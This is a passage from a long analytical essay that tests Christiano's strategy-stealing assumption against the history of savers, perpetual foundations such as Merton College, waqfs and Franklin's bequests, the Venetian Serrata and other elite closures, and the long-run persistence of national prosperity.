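Secrecy also helps keep companies private. When much of a company's value lies in unpublished technology, outsiders struggle to value the company, and publishing the details could help competitors. Small investors can't afford to investigate, so they offer less for the shares than a large private investor would. Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, and that economists mainly attribute the rise to the growing importance of intangible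 assets such as this technology. Ordinary savers still have some indirect access to private companies, because listed companies own stakes in them and banks lend them depositors' money.

### What an index fund can copy

An index fund holds all the shares in a market in proportion to their value, and it usually charges very little because it employs nobody to pick them. It spreads fixed costs over many savers, so someone with $1,000 can own a tiny part of every large listed company. Its investors also have less need for superior information, because they can accept the prices that better-informed traders have set.

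Swedish households in the middle of the wealth distribution could have closed much of the gap in financial returns by copying the proportion the richest held in shares and funds. They kept only about a fifth of their financial assets in these, compared with three fifths for the richest 0.01%. Bach and colleagues' figures imply that raising this to three fifths, without changing which shares and funds they held, would have increased their expected return on financial assets from 1.2% to 3.6% above Treasury bills. The richest had 4.8%, so the change would have closed two thirds of the gap.

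These households may have had good reasons to keep cash, since they needed their small reserves for emergencies. Their pensions already gave them some of the same advantages. Swedish pension funds pooled contributions from millions of people and had an expected return of about 3.5% above bills, almost three times what households in the middle could expect on the financial assets they managed themselves.

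Savers can also copy a good strategy and then abandon it. Between 2005 and 2015, Norwegian households earned 5.4 percentage points a year more on listed shares than on Treasury bills, while the market earned 11.2 points more. Fagereng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to people who bought when prices peaked and sold near the bottom in 2008–2009. Investing in an index fund would not have prevented such badly timed trades.

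### Saving and spending

Two families can own the same index fund and still end up with different amounts of wealth if one spends more of its wealth each year. Spending less requires no secret knowledge or minimum investment, but a family can do it only if it has enough to live on.

Trammell cites two studies that found the rich save more than the poor. Piketty's explanation is that poor people must spend most of their income on food and housing. Trammell doubts that this is the main reason, because saving rates keep rising with income all the way to the top of the income distribution.

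Suppose everyone needs $20,000 a year and saves a fifth of whatever they earn above that. Someone who earns $25,000 saves 4% of their income, compared with 16% at $100,000, 19.6% at $1 million, and just under 20% at $10 million. Basic needs can therefore explain a large gap in saving rates between poor and comfortable households, but only a small one between millionaires and billionaires.

Preferences could explain the rest. Rich people may care more about leaving money to their children, or they may run out of things they want to buy. Causation could also run the other way, because patient people save more and so become rich. These explanations are hard to separate because economists can observe what people save but not how patient they are.

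The reason a family doesn't save more matters for the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano concedes that a group which spends its resources on other things will lose influence to groups that don't. A family that could save more but prefers to travel has an equally good strategy available and chooses something it values more, but a family that spends everything on rent and food doesn't have that choice.

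Christiano's assumption is about groups with similar total wealth, however, so a family with $1 billion should be compared with 1,000 families with $1 million each, rather than with a single poor family. If the 1,000 families pool their money, they can afford the same advisers, meet the same minimum investments and buy whole companies. But if each needs $40,000 a year to live on, together they spend 4% of their wealth, while the billionaire can live in luxury on 1%. Pooling doesn't reduce their living expenses, so they can match the billionaire's saving rate only if they earn most of their living by working.

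## Endowments, religious foundations and trusts that last for centuries

Deaths, divided estates and heirs who overspend can break up a family fortune. Perpetual institutions, such as colleges, religious foundations and trusts with no fixed end, avoid most of these dangers, and their wealth has far longer to grow. At 5% a year, £1,000 becomes about £17 million in 200 years. No old institution owns more than a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, although a single pound invested at that rate in 1264, when Merton College, Oxford, received its first statutes, would now be worth many times the world's total.

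### Colleges that spend their income

Founders gave land to colleges so that the rents would feed, house and pay scholars, and the colleges spent most of the income on this. If a college earns 5% a year on £1,000 and spends four fifths of the return, the money grows by 1% a year and reaches about £7,300 after 200 years.

The fellows who governed the Oxford and Cambridge colleges also had a personal reason not to save. From the sixteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, most colleges let land at a low fixed rent and charged the tenant a lump sum, called a fine, to renew the lease. The fellows usually divided the fines among themselves. They could have raised the college's income by letting the leases run out and then charging full rent. But leases often ran for 21 years, and most fellows had to resign if they married, so they would have given up their own income for the benefit of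 later fellows. Most colleges kept the old system until the 1850s, when Parliament let them borrow to replace the lost fines.

### The confiscation of the monasteries

Saving more would not have protected a foundation from a government that wanted its property. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, count 825 monasteries in England and Wales in 1535. Together with the cathedrals and parish churches, they owned about a third of the land. Henry VIII ordered a survey of the Church's property and income, and between 1536 and 1540 Parliament transferred everything the monasteries owned to the Crown. Henry first meant to keep the land for its income, but he soon began selling it, usually for 20 times its annual income, to pay for a war with France.

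The monasteries had been capable landlords. After the Black Death, many other landlords had to grant perpetual tenancies at fixed money rents, which inflation later eroded. The monasteries bargained harder. Heldring and colleagues found that only 13% of 2,136 recorded tenancies on monastic land were of this kind, compared with about a third across England as a whole. Many monasteries also owned manors scattered across the country, which protected them against a bad harvest in one county. But the king could seize all of these manors, and the monks could not legally sell their land and put the money somewhere safer.

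Henry VIII was able to take the monasteries' land because he controlled the law and the means to enforce it, a strategy no abbot could copy. Many of the people who then bought the land had been the monasteries' own bailiffs and stewards. The gentry's share of English land rose from about 25% in 1436 to between 45% and 50% in 1688, largely at the expense of the Church and the Crown.

### The waqf and its founder's terms

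Foundations in the Middle East had better protection. A waqf is a trust under Islamic law whose founder permanently gives up property, traditionally land or buildings, to fund a chosen service, such as a mosque, a hospital or a soup kitchen. Rulers often confiscated private wealth but hesitated to take property that religious law made sacred. Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, argues that many founders therefore used waqfs to protect their wealth. A founder could appoint himself manager, pay himself a large salary and provide for his descendants.

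Waqf status often protected property from confiscation, though not always. Six Mamluk rulers of Egypt tried to confiscate major waqfs in the two and a half centuries before 1517, mostly without success. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of waqf villages in the 1470s, but his son gave them back.

Property that entered the system tended to stay in it, so the waqfs' combined share grew as new founders added more. By the end of the eighteenth century, about 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue. Waqfs owned half of Algeria's farmland in the middle of the nineteenth century and three quarters of Turkey's arable land in 1923. These estimates are rough, but Kuran says nobody disputes their order of magnitude. Perpetual institutions can therefore collectively come to own a large part of a country even if no single one builds a vast fortune through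 compounding.

The same rules that protected a waqf's property also made it hard to manage. A manager had to follow the founder's instructions exactly. If the founder had written that a farm should grow cabbages, the manager could not plant apple trees. If trade routes moved and left a roadside inn empty, he could not spend its endowment on a port. He could not pool resources with another waqf unless the deed allowed it. Many Ottoman deeds let managers make certain changes, but usually only once. In 1789 the manager of Jerusalem's Haseki Sultan complex, which owned 26 villages, decided against hiring a money changer because the founder had not provided for one 237 years earlier.

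Kuran argues that by the nineteenth century these rigidities had made waqfs look so inadequate that modernising governments could nationalise their property. Some seizures can be explained without this argument. When Greece took waqf land covering about a third of the country in 1829, it had just won independence from the Ottomans and had little reason to respect their foundations. Other scholars stress that managers and judges often bent the rules. Kuran replies that evading the rules took resources and taught people to disrespect the law.

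His comparison with England makes the argument more plausible. One legal scholar he cites thought that Merton's statutes of 1264 would have passed as a waqf deed if written in Arabic. English trustees later gained wide powers to sell, reinvest and reorganise, whereas waqf managers gained similar freedom only in the twentieth century. We cannot tell from this comparison how much the rigid terms reduced growth, because the two regions differed in many other ways.

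### Mortmain and the Thellusson will

English rulers also limited how much property could pass into permanent ownership. When a landowner gave an estate to a monastery, the Crown lost the feudal payments due when a landowner died. The Statutes of Mortmain (from the French for "dead hand") prohibited such gifts in 1279 and 1290. Heldring and colleagues report that new monastic foundations dropped considerably after 1300. Donors instead began to endow chantries, private chapels where priests prayed for them.

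Judges developed the rule against perpetuities for family property. In its classic form, the rule voids a future gift unless it is certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the donor made it. *The Rule Against Accumulation*, a chapter from an old law textbook, explains that this limits how long an owner can tie up land. The rule was originally also the only limit on how long trustees could save the income.

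Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker, used nearly all the time the rule allowed. When he died in 1797, he left about £600,000 in trust and told the trustees to reinvest all the income in land until his sons, and any grandsons and their children born or conceived in his lifetime, had all died. Three male descendants would then divide the fund. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) quotes a forecast from the first court case that the fund would exceed £19 million if it earned 5% for 70 years.

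Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, thought the will unkind but legal. He upheld it in 1799 and then introduced a bill to stop anyone copying it. One supporter of the bill warned that a person who owned too much could endanger the state. The Accumulations Act 1800 allowed trustees to save income for only one of four periods, such as the donor's lifetime or the 21 years after his death. Money earning 5% a year grows 30-fold in 70 years but less than threefold in 21.

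Parliament banned the strategy before anyone knew whether it worked, and in Thellusson's case it failed. The last of the nine relatives on whose lives the trust depended died in 1856, and in 1859 the estate was worth little more than £500,000. Legal costs explain only part of the shortfall, although historians of the case tend to blame the lawyers. The litigation produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000, but if the trust had paid all of that on its first day, the remaining £450,000 would still have grown to about £8 million by 1856 at 5%. The land evidently earned much less. According to a later Lord Chancellor, it brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, about 3.3% of the fund, and little more than £22,000 in 1831. If the trustees had been reinvesting most of the income, it should have risen far more than that in over thirty years.

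### Benjamin Franklin's 200-year bequests

Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, with instructions covering the next two centuries. The cities were to lend the money at interest to young tradesmen starting businesses. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years, as it would at 5%. According to *The Last Page*, an article on the bequests, each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 again. By Franklin's arithmetic, this would also grow 131-fold, to £4,061,000, of which the city would get £1,061,000 and the state £3 million.

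At the exchange rate of Franklin's day, £4,061,000 was about $18 million. In 1990 Boston had more than $4.6 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*, which blames defaults, incompetence, poor records and graft. (Other accounts give slightly different totals.)

Philadelphia's fund grew by about 3.2% a year between 1790 and 1907, from £1,000 (about $4,440) to $172,350. The city then transferred $133,076 to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. If nothing else went in or out, the remaining $39,274 grew by about 5% a year until 1990, almost exactly the rate Franklin had assumed. The fund therefore fell behind mostly in its first century, when borrowers defaulted and the apprenticeship system that was supposed to supply them died out.

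Boston probably did better because its managers followed Franklin's instructions less closely. From the 1820s they put much of the money with a life-insurance company instead of lending it to tradesmen. Philadelphia kept lending to its residents, mainly for mortgages between 1940 and 1990, if the blog post *People in the 1990s had their mortgages financed thanks to Benjamin Franklin!* (2013) is right.

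Both funds could have earned more. Carosa (2017), in *The Tale of Two Trusts*, compares Boston's fund, which grew by 75% in the 1950s, with a private fund that grew by 285%. He blames the involvement of public officials for Boston's slower growth. But the private fund may have grown faster simply because it owned more shares. American shares returned about 19% a year in that decade, including dividends, while the private fund's growth works out at about 14% a year.

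Even if Franklin's Boston fund had earned 5% a year throughout and spent nothing, it would have grown more slowly than the American economy. GDP grew from about $190 million in 1790 to about $6 trillion in 1990, or 5.3% a year before adjusting for inflation. The fund would have reached about $77 million but shrunk by nearly half relative to GDP. The actual fund, which also paid for public works, shrank by about 97% relative to GDP.

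### Foundations that disappeared

People remember Merton and Franklin because their money lasted. A fair estimate of how well perpetual institutions keep their share has to include those that disappeared. About two dozen of the Oxford and Cambridge colleges that existed in 1535 survive today. If we add them to the 825 monasteries, the survivors make up about 3% of the total. A donor who had divided his money equally among all these foundations would have lost about 97% of his original share, even if every survivor had kept pace with national wealth.

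Even a small annual risk can have this effect. A foundation with a 1-in-200 chance of confiscation each year has about an 8% chance of lasting 500 years. On average, the risk reduces wealth by as much as losing half a percentage point of return every year. Pooling risk across foundations doesn't help much, because a government that takes one monastery's land is likely to take the others' too.

The English Church survived, but its share of land and wealth fell. Just before the Dissolution it held about a third of the land. By 1688 the Church and the Crown together held only 5–10%. The Church Commissioners, who manage the Church of England's main endowment, now own roughly 100,000 acres, or about 0.3% of England. Their whole fund, including stocks, is worth about £11 billion. That is less than 0.1% of British household wealth, whereas the Church's land in 1535 was worth about 20% of national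 wealth if land made up 60% of the total.

These figures exclude churches, cathedrals and land owned by dioceses, but including them would not bring the share close to its old level. Confiscation explains only the first part of the fall. Since 1688 the Church has kept most of its property rights, but it has spent much of its income on the clergy while the rest of the economy has grown. It still ranks among England's larger institutional landowners, even though its share is now tiny.

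### What the money paid for

A foundation can keep its money long after its original purpose is gone. The fellows of All Souls College, Oxford, founded in 1438, had a duty to pray for the souls of the dead, including those killed in England's wars with France. The Reformation ended those prayers, and the college now supports academic research. In the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey closed some twenty monasteries and used the wealth their founders had given to support monks to endow a college at Oxford and a school in Ipswich.

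When a charity's purpose becomes impossible or impractical, English and American courts can redirect the money to a similar one. The doctrine is called *cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. By the time the Massachusetts court gave its final judgment on his will in 1867, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. The court gave the first sum to support freed people in the South and the second to poor black people in and around Boston. It refused to enforce another bequest, for women's rights, because a charity could not aim to change the law.

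Franklin's money also stayed fairly close to his purpose. Boston's fund lent money to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990, according to Mental Floss. In 1990 Boston's money went to a technical college that the fund's first century of savings had helped to found, and Philadelphia's went to training and scholarships for young people. Massachusetts had passed a law in 1958 to end Boston's trust early and give everything to the college, but a court challenge followed, according to Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died*. When the fund matured, the state was due about three quarters of it and had a two-year budget deficit of nearly $1 billion, according to *Bicentennial*, a book chapter on the two cities.

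Broad terms avoid the waqf's rigidity but make it harder to prevent, or even identify, drift from the founders' intentions. Henry Ford's son Edsel set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with a charter that allowed almost any charitable work. His son Henry Ford II resigned from its board in 1976, complaining that its staff did not appreciate the capitalist system that had produced its money. The trustees could reply that the charter did not require this, and no court could settle the matter because the founders had never stated their wishes clearly enough.

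A sixteenth-century noble who wanted priests to say masses for his soul forever would have had trouble avoiding the value drift that Christiano describes. If he had endowed a monastery, Henry VIII would have taken the money, and if he had endowed a chantry, Parliament would have taken it in 1547. A college might have kept the money, but its Protestant fellows would have stopped the masses. If he had left his land to his descendants, they could have kept all of it and still changed their religion.

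Slow drift would have been nearly as damaging. If each generation of trustees had redirected a tenth of the money that still served his purpose, less than a fifth of it would do so after 16 generations. Other nobles had the same problem, so he might have kept pace with them in wealth while the aims they all started with lost most of their influence. (Trammell suggests that AI could give ancestors firmer control over what they leave.)

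### Payout rules and perpetual trusts today

American law now makes it hard for a charitable foundation to grow as Franklin hoped. Under rules introduced in 1969 and later revised, private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. If American household wealth kept growing at its recent 5.7% a year, a foundation would have to earn about 11% a year to keep its share of that wealth, and one that earned 7% would lose half its share roughly every 20 years. Universities are exempt from this payout rule, but since 2026 those with the largest endowments per student have faced a tax of up to 8% on their investment income.

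Families have more freedom to accumulate wealth in trusts. South Dakota abolished its rule against perpetuities in 1983, and Delaware did so in 1995 for most trust property other than land. Nevada lets trusts last 365 years. A 1986 federal tax law made such trusts more attractive by taxing gifts that skip a generation but exempting a fixed amount, now $15 million per donor. In a perpetual trust, the exempt amount and its growth can escape estate tax for as long as the trust lasts, and the trustees need not pay anything out unless the deed requires it. If the fund grew by 3% a year after inflation, income tax and costs, $15 million would become nearly $290 million in today's money after a century.

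England has also relaxed its rules for family trusts. Under a 2009 Act, most new ones can last 125 years and save their income throughout, while charities can generally save theirs for only 21 years. Thellusson's plan would therefore be legal again, largely as he wrote it.

The new perpetual trusts still face most of the old dangers. Trustees can invest badly, descendants can go to court, and a legislature that created a tax exemption can withdraw it. Even the oldest trusts created under South Dakota's 1983 law have lasted little more than 40 years, about two thirds as long as Thellusson's trust did.

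## Elites that kept their position by restricting entry

The Accumulations Act of 1800 stopped rich families from copying Thellusson's plan. Ruling groups have also used the law to stop outsiders from copying the strategies that made the rulers rich, a practice sociologists call closure.

### Closure and competition

The term "closure" comes from Max Weber, whose *Open and Closed Relationships* (1947, an English translation of his earlier work) calls a relationship closed to the extent that its rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or attach conditions to it. He expected groups to admit newcomers when they hoped to gain from larger numbers, and to exclude them when they hoped to gain from a monopoly. Medieval guilds did both at different times.

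In *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979), the British sociologist Frank Parkin built a theory of class on Weber's idea of social closure, in which groups try to increase their rewards by restricting resources and opportunities to "a limited circle of eligibles". He thought the main means of closure under capitalism were private property and professional credentials. Reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that property is a privilege in itself, and only secondarily a way of protecting one. If owning a factory counts as closure, every fortune lasts because of closure, and the term can no longer be used to distinguish a monopolist from someone who competes well.

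A narrower and more useful test of closure here is whether the rules or the existing members would turn away an outsider who had the money, the skill and the wish to do what insiders do. A merchant faces closure if the law forbids him to sail ships as good as his rival's, but not if he loses business because his rival's ships are better.

Licensing can screen for competence or restrict entry regardless of it. A medical exam that tests only what doctors need to know excludes people who can't do the work. But if the profession allows only 500 passes a year, it excludes the 501st candidate however good she is. Motives don't help much to distinguish these cases, because Weber found that groups usually combine a concern for quality with an interest in keeping scarce opportunities for themselves.

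High fees at a school make copying harder, but they are not closure by this test, since any family with enough money can pay them. A school that reserves places for the children of former pupils does practise closure. The distinction is less clear when the rules look open but some families are better at using them. The education sociologist Stephen Ball describes how families use school choice rules to achieve closure in practice.

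Elites can marry within their class without a written rule. If every rich family refuses to marry a capable and wealthy outsider, the custom excludes him as effectively as a law would, though any one family can break it. In 1422 Venice added a law to the custom that barred a nobleman's son from inheriting noble status if his mother was of "low or vile condition".

### How trade opened Venetian politics

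Venice's elite had once been much easier to enter. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, attribute this partly to a contract known in Venice as the colleganza and elsewhere as the commenda. An investor who stayed at home supplied capital to a merchant, who traded with it overseas. The investor usually received three quarters of any profit and the merchant one quarter. The investor bore any losses, up to the amount he had put in.

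In August 1199 Giovanni Agadi entrusted 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Zaccaria Stagnario for a voyage to Constantinople. A good voyage could earn more than 100%. At 100%, Agadi would have got back 525 pounds and Stagnario would have earned 75 without investing any money. By 1207 Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, held high office in Venetian Constantinople and was investing in other men's voyages.

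Merchants who grew rich in this way wanted a say in government. Endorsing one of the doge's documents was a sign of social standing, and the number of endorsers rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982. On average, 59% of those whose names are legible came from families that appear in no earlier Venetian document. After 1032, doges could no longer appoint their successors, and in 1172 leading merchants set up an elected parliament, the Great Council. Because each of these reforms followed a commercial boom, Puga and Trefler infer that trade drove them. Other events mattered too, since the council was created after a mob killed a doge who had returned from a disastrous naval expedition.

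Lists of the council's members survive for many of the years between 1261 and 1296. Puga and Trefler grouped the 8,178 legible names by clan and compared the first few sessions with the last. At the start, 162 families held all the seats and 21 of them held half. About 30 years later, 47 of the 162 had no seats, and 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Most of the new families were in long-distance trade.

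The original families still held 87% of the seats, so as a group they were losing less than half a per cent of their share each year. At that pace, their share would have taken about 150 years to halve. But some great clans were falling quickly in rank. The Falier, who had given Venice two doges, dropped from 6th place to 17th.

### The Serrata

In Venice, four motions to protect the established families failed between 1286 and 1296. A fifth passed on 28 February 1297 and began what Venetians called the Serrata, or closure. Anyone who had sat in the Great Council during the previous four years could keep his seat with the support of 12 members of the Council of Forty, which older families controlled. Newcomers faced much higher barriers. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members of the Great Council could sit in it.

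The families who closed the council first enlarged it from an average of 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families represented in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the Serrata, although 31 of these had held seats earlier in the thirteenth century.

Puga and Trefler explain the council's enlargement with a model in which outsiders revolt if they can win. Suppose each council member is worth three outsiders in a fight, because the council controls the state's forces. If 60% of Venetians are too poor to hope for a seat, closing the council harms only the 30% in the middle, and the richest 10%, who hold the seats, can hold them off. Closing trade harms every commoner, so the council needs a quarter of the population on its side to hold off the other three quarters, and it can reach that share by admitting the most dangerous outsiders.

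The authorities also used force. They hanged the leaders of a plot in 1300, and when an armed rising nearly succeeded in 1310, the council responded by setting up the Council of Ten, which acquired its own police force and became the state's instrument of repression. But historians disagree about what the rebels wanted, and some blame personal grievances or feuds between clans. If those historians are right, the Serrata met less resistance than the model implies.

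### Who could still trade

The nobles then restricted trade. Between 1321 and 1329 the state took over the galley convoys, which carried silk, spices and other valuable goods, and began auctioning the use of each galley only to nobles. A law of 1324 also forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. This undermined the colleganza, which existed to let merchants trade with more than they owned.

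To see whether the restrictions worked, Puga and Trefler read 2,833 commercial documents and found 381 colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342. They classed people as commoners if their families had no seat in the council between 1261 and 1323. Commoners took part in 51% of the contracts from 1241 to 1261 and 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, but in only one of the 34 that survive from 1324 onwards.

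The drop in 1324 is less certain than it looks, because all 34 of the later contracts come from a single notary. Commoners appear in 7 of his 44 earlier contracts, so the share in his records fell from 16% to 3%. If nothing had changed, a fall that large would still happen by chance about one time in sixteen. The longer decline from 51% is harder to dismiss, though no contracts survive from 1262–1309, and commoners kept trading bulk goods on less profitable routes.

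Weber noted that a group closed to outsiders can still let its members compete with one another. At first, many nobles shared in the galley trade. Each galley had 24 shares. In 1445–1452 the winning bidder's family held an average of 56% of them, and by 1500 one family often held them all. Bidders who controlled a convoy could then fix prices. In 1506 one merchant told his son to agree with the other galley operators to push down the price of wool in Valencia, and the operators later colluded to raise it in Venice.

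Even the richest families could rarely pay for a convoy alone, so they raised money through marriage alliances. Puga and Trefler mapped 6,959 marriages between noble families from 1400 to 1599 and scored each family by its *centrality*, which is high for families that often married into other well-connected families. The 12 families that dominated the galley trade between 1495 and 1529 were all in the top tenth for centrality in the 1400s. Every family in that top tenth had been in the top quarter for council seats before the Serrata. None of the families that first entered during the enlargement became important in the marriage network.

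Part of this continuity may reflect clan size. A clan with many sons would have had more council seats in 1280, more weddings in 1450 and more people to buy galley shares, even if its members were no richer than other nobles. But centrality is also correlated with wealth, as measured by the tax assessment of 1379 (rank correlation 0.74).

The other nobles kept their rank, but many had little wealth. One historian thought that most were poor by the late 14th century. They still had votes, which they used to reserve government jobs for nobles who needed the income.

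### Holding Venice while Venice lost ground

The law stopped the rivals of the Contarini and the Morosini, Venice's two best-connected clans, from profiting from long-distance trade, as they had done for generations. The two clans are therefore not evidence that a group can keep its share when rivals are free to copy it. We can't tell how the great families would have fared without that law. The best evidence is the council lists from before 1297, when several of these families were losing ground.

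A defender of the strategy-stealing assumption could reply that it applies to groups of similar size, and that the excluded merchants were the smaller group once the ruling families' police force is counted along with their money. This is fair, but it makes the assumption harder to use. If a group's size includes its power to make laws, we can't infer from its share of wealth which strategies it can use.

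Venetian law also didn't bind foreigners. The council could keep a commoner out of a galley auction, but it couldn't stop the Portuguese from sailing round Africa to India, as they did from 1498, or the Dutch from trading in the Mediterranean. Suppose a clan controls 5% of Venetian trade throughout, while Venice's share of European long-distance trade falls from 20% to 4%. The clan's share of European long-distance trade then falls from 1% to 0.2%.

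Closure may have contributed to Venice's decline. By the mid-1500s industry had overtaken shipping as the main support of the Venetian economy, and one historian of the galleys blames the monopoly for the nobles' declining interest in the sea. But Venice prospered for much of the 15th century, long after the Serrata, and its distance from the Atlantic would have been a disadvantage even if entry had stayed open.

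### Why an elite may block growth

People who hold political power can write economic rules that make them rich, then use that wealth to pay for the votes, soldiers or organisation they need to stay in power. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have developed this idea in many works with several co-authors.

The rules can change while the same people benefit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper on the economics prize for Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, describes institutions as almost persistent by definition. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020), in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, stress instead that most institutions are in constant flux, although past choices shape how they change. Venice fits this second description. It revised its rules on who counted as noble at least six times between 1297 and 1422, and the same clans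 kept their position.

The theory also explains why an elite might refuse a change that would make it richer if the change also made it more likely to lose power. Suppose an elite receives 100 a year and has a 5% chance of losing power and all its income. A new railway would raise its income to 120 but would also create rich industrialists and crowded cities, raising the chance of losing power to 25%. Its expected income would fall from 95 to 90, so it blocks the railway. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) uses this argument to explain why the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary were slow to allow railways and factories.

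Whether an elite blocks growth depends on how secure it is. If the railway left the risk at 5%, the elite would expect an income of 114 and would build it. An elite already at high risk of falling may also accept change. If its risk is 40% without the railway and 45% with it, building the railway raises its expected income from 60 to 66. The elites most likely to block growth are those that are safe now but would not be safe afterwards.

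In principle, the industrialists could offer the elite a pension in return for the railway, but nobody could make them keep paying once they held power. Likewise, if the elite let newcomers trade, nobody could hold it to a promise not to confiscate their profits later.

Venice's nobles also had a simpler motive for excluding rich commoners. In Puga and Trefler's model, investors compete for the same travelling merchants, so with fewer investors the nobles can offer merchants worse terms and immediately make more profit. An elite with that motive gives up nothing by closing trade, even if the city as a whole loses.

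### The dispute over England's open elite

In *An Open Elite?* (1984), Lawrence Stone and Jeanne C. Fawtier Stone traced the owners of large country houses in Hertfordshire, Northamptonshire and Northumberland from 1540 to 1880 and found that only a small minority had made their money in business. Their finding challenged historians' long-held view that the English elite, unlike continental nobilities, was open to any successful merchant who bought an estate. Newcomers were more common in Hertfordshire, which was close to London. When a family had no son, it often left the house to a more distant relative who took the family's surname, so the name could survive even when the male line did not.

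Critics, including the historians Eileen and David Spring, thought the Stones' evidence was compatible with a much more open elite. How open the elite appears depends partly on whether one counts owners or houses. If 100 houses had ten owners each over three centuries, and 70 of the 1,000 owners were businessmen who had bought their houses, businessmen would make up only 7% of owners, because most owners inherit, but they could have bought as many as 70 of the 100 houses. The study also leaves out the smaller houses where a merchant might have started.

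Rubinstein found that few of the richest businessmen of the 19th century bought great estates. Thompson replied that many bought land if one includes smaller purchases and those made by their sons.

Even if the Stones were right about the numbers, a low rate of entry doesn't prove that the elite was closed. No law stopped a brewer from buying a country house. Weber observed that a closed group opens to outsiders to the extent that members can sell their places without the others' consent. An English landowner could sell his estate unless it was tied up in a settlement. Settlements restricted entry by keeping many estates off the market, but some merchants may also have preferred to keep their money in trade.

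Overseas trade was also more open in England. Puga and Trefler cite research by Saumitra Jha on about 500 members of the Long Parliament of 1640–1660. Shares in overseas companies had given people outside the merchant class a stake in foreign trade, which helped unite them against the Crown's control of it. The colleganza had played a similar part in Venice before the Serrata.

### The end of legal exclusion in the American South

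White Southerners rebuilt a closed society after emancipation. Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* uses the South to show how economic institutions can outlast political ones. Freed men gained the vote after the Civil War, but planters still owned most of the land. From 1890 Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to remove most black voters. Segregation and laws restricting workers' freedom to leave their employers helped keep black labour cheap.

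Legal exclusion then collapsed within a few years. Machines were replacing cotton pickers by the 1950s, so planters had less to gain from defending exclusion. The civil rights movement also persuaded Congress to override the states. In Mississippi, the share of eligible black adults registered to vote rose from less than 7% before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to about 60% two years after it.

White Southerners' share of votes and offices fell quickly, but a large racial gap in wealth remained. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median white household in the United States had about six times as much wealth as the median black household. Slavery and segregation may not be the only causes of this gap. But even after everyone else received the same legal rights, families who had been free to buy land, borrow and attend good schools could pass on what they had gained. Someone who looked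 only at the years since 1965 could easily mistake the lasting effects of earlier restrictions for success in open competition.

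## The persistence of national and regional prosperity

A family's share of world wealth depends partly on how its country does, as Venice's nobles found when trade moved to the Atlantic. Economists have traced the prosperity of countries back much further than that of any family, in one case 3,000 years.

### Old technology and present income

*Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) scores the predecessors of more than 100 modern countries by the technologies they used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500. Each score is the average of five sector scores from 0 to 1: farming, transport, industry, communications and warfare. Korea in 1000 BC scores 1 for farming, and 1 for industry because it had pottery and metalwork. It scores 0.5 for transport, with pack animals but no wheeled vehicles, and 0.5 for warfare, with bronze weapons but no iron ones. It scores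 0 for communications because it had no writing, so its overall score is 0.6.

The scores are crude because they record only whether anyone used a technology, not how many people did, and because each country gets the score of the most advanced culture that lived within its present borders. But they probably measure something real, since the scores for 1000 BC and AD 1500 come from different sources and still have a correlation of 0.69.

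By themselves, the technology scores for 1000 BC and AD 0 are weak predictors of which countries are rich today. The score for 1500 is a better predictor, accounting for 18% of the variation in the logarithm of income per head in 2002. A country that had every technology on the 1500 list is, on average, about five times as rich today as one that had none.

The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fit this pattern worst. They had some of the lowest scores in 1500 and are now among the richest countries, but most of their people descend from Europeans who arrived later. Putterman and Weil (2010), in *Post-1500 Population Flows and The Long-Run Determinants of Economic Growth and Inequality*, estimated where the ancestors of each country's present population lived in 1500. If 80% of a country's people descend from places that scored 0.9 and 20% from places that scored 0.3, its ancestry-adjusted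 score is 0.78, regardless of its territory's own score in 1500.

Putterman and Weil found that this kind of adjustment greatly improves predictions of present income from early development. When Comin and colleagues applied it to their technology scores, the score for 1500 accounted for 50% of the variation in income instead of 18%. The income gap associated with having all the technologies rather than none grew from a factor of five to a factor of 26, or somewhere between 6 and 13 after controlling for latitude, climate and access to the sea. The history of a country's territory added almost nothing to the prediction once they accounted for the history of its people.

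The likely reason is that migrants took their skills, crops, laws and trading contacts with them. They also took weapons and often seized the best land. Putterman and Weil found that countries whose people descend from places with very different early histories tend to be more unequal today, so some old differences between peoples may have survived inside the countries they moved to.

Comin and colleagues think that old technology makes new technology easier to adopt. Railways combined steam engines with rails, and printers needed metalworkers who could cast type. If this is right, how easily a society can copy a rival depends on the technology and skills it already has. A society without metalworkers could not build a printing press even after studying one.

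Good government or a favourable climate could produce the same pattern by making a country quick to adopt all technologies. To test this, Comin and colleagues compared sectors within the same country. After they controlled for country-wide influences on adoption, a 10-point lead in a sector in 1500 was associated with a lead of about 3 points in that sector today. This is decent evidence that existing technology helps a sector adopt new technology, though most of the early lead has disappeared.

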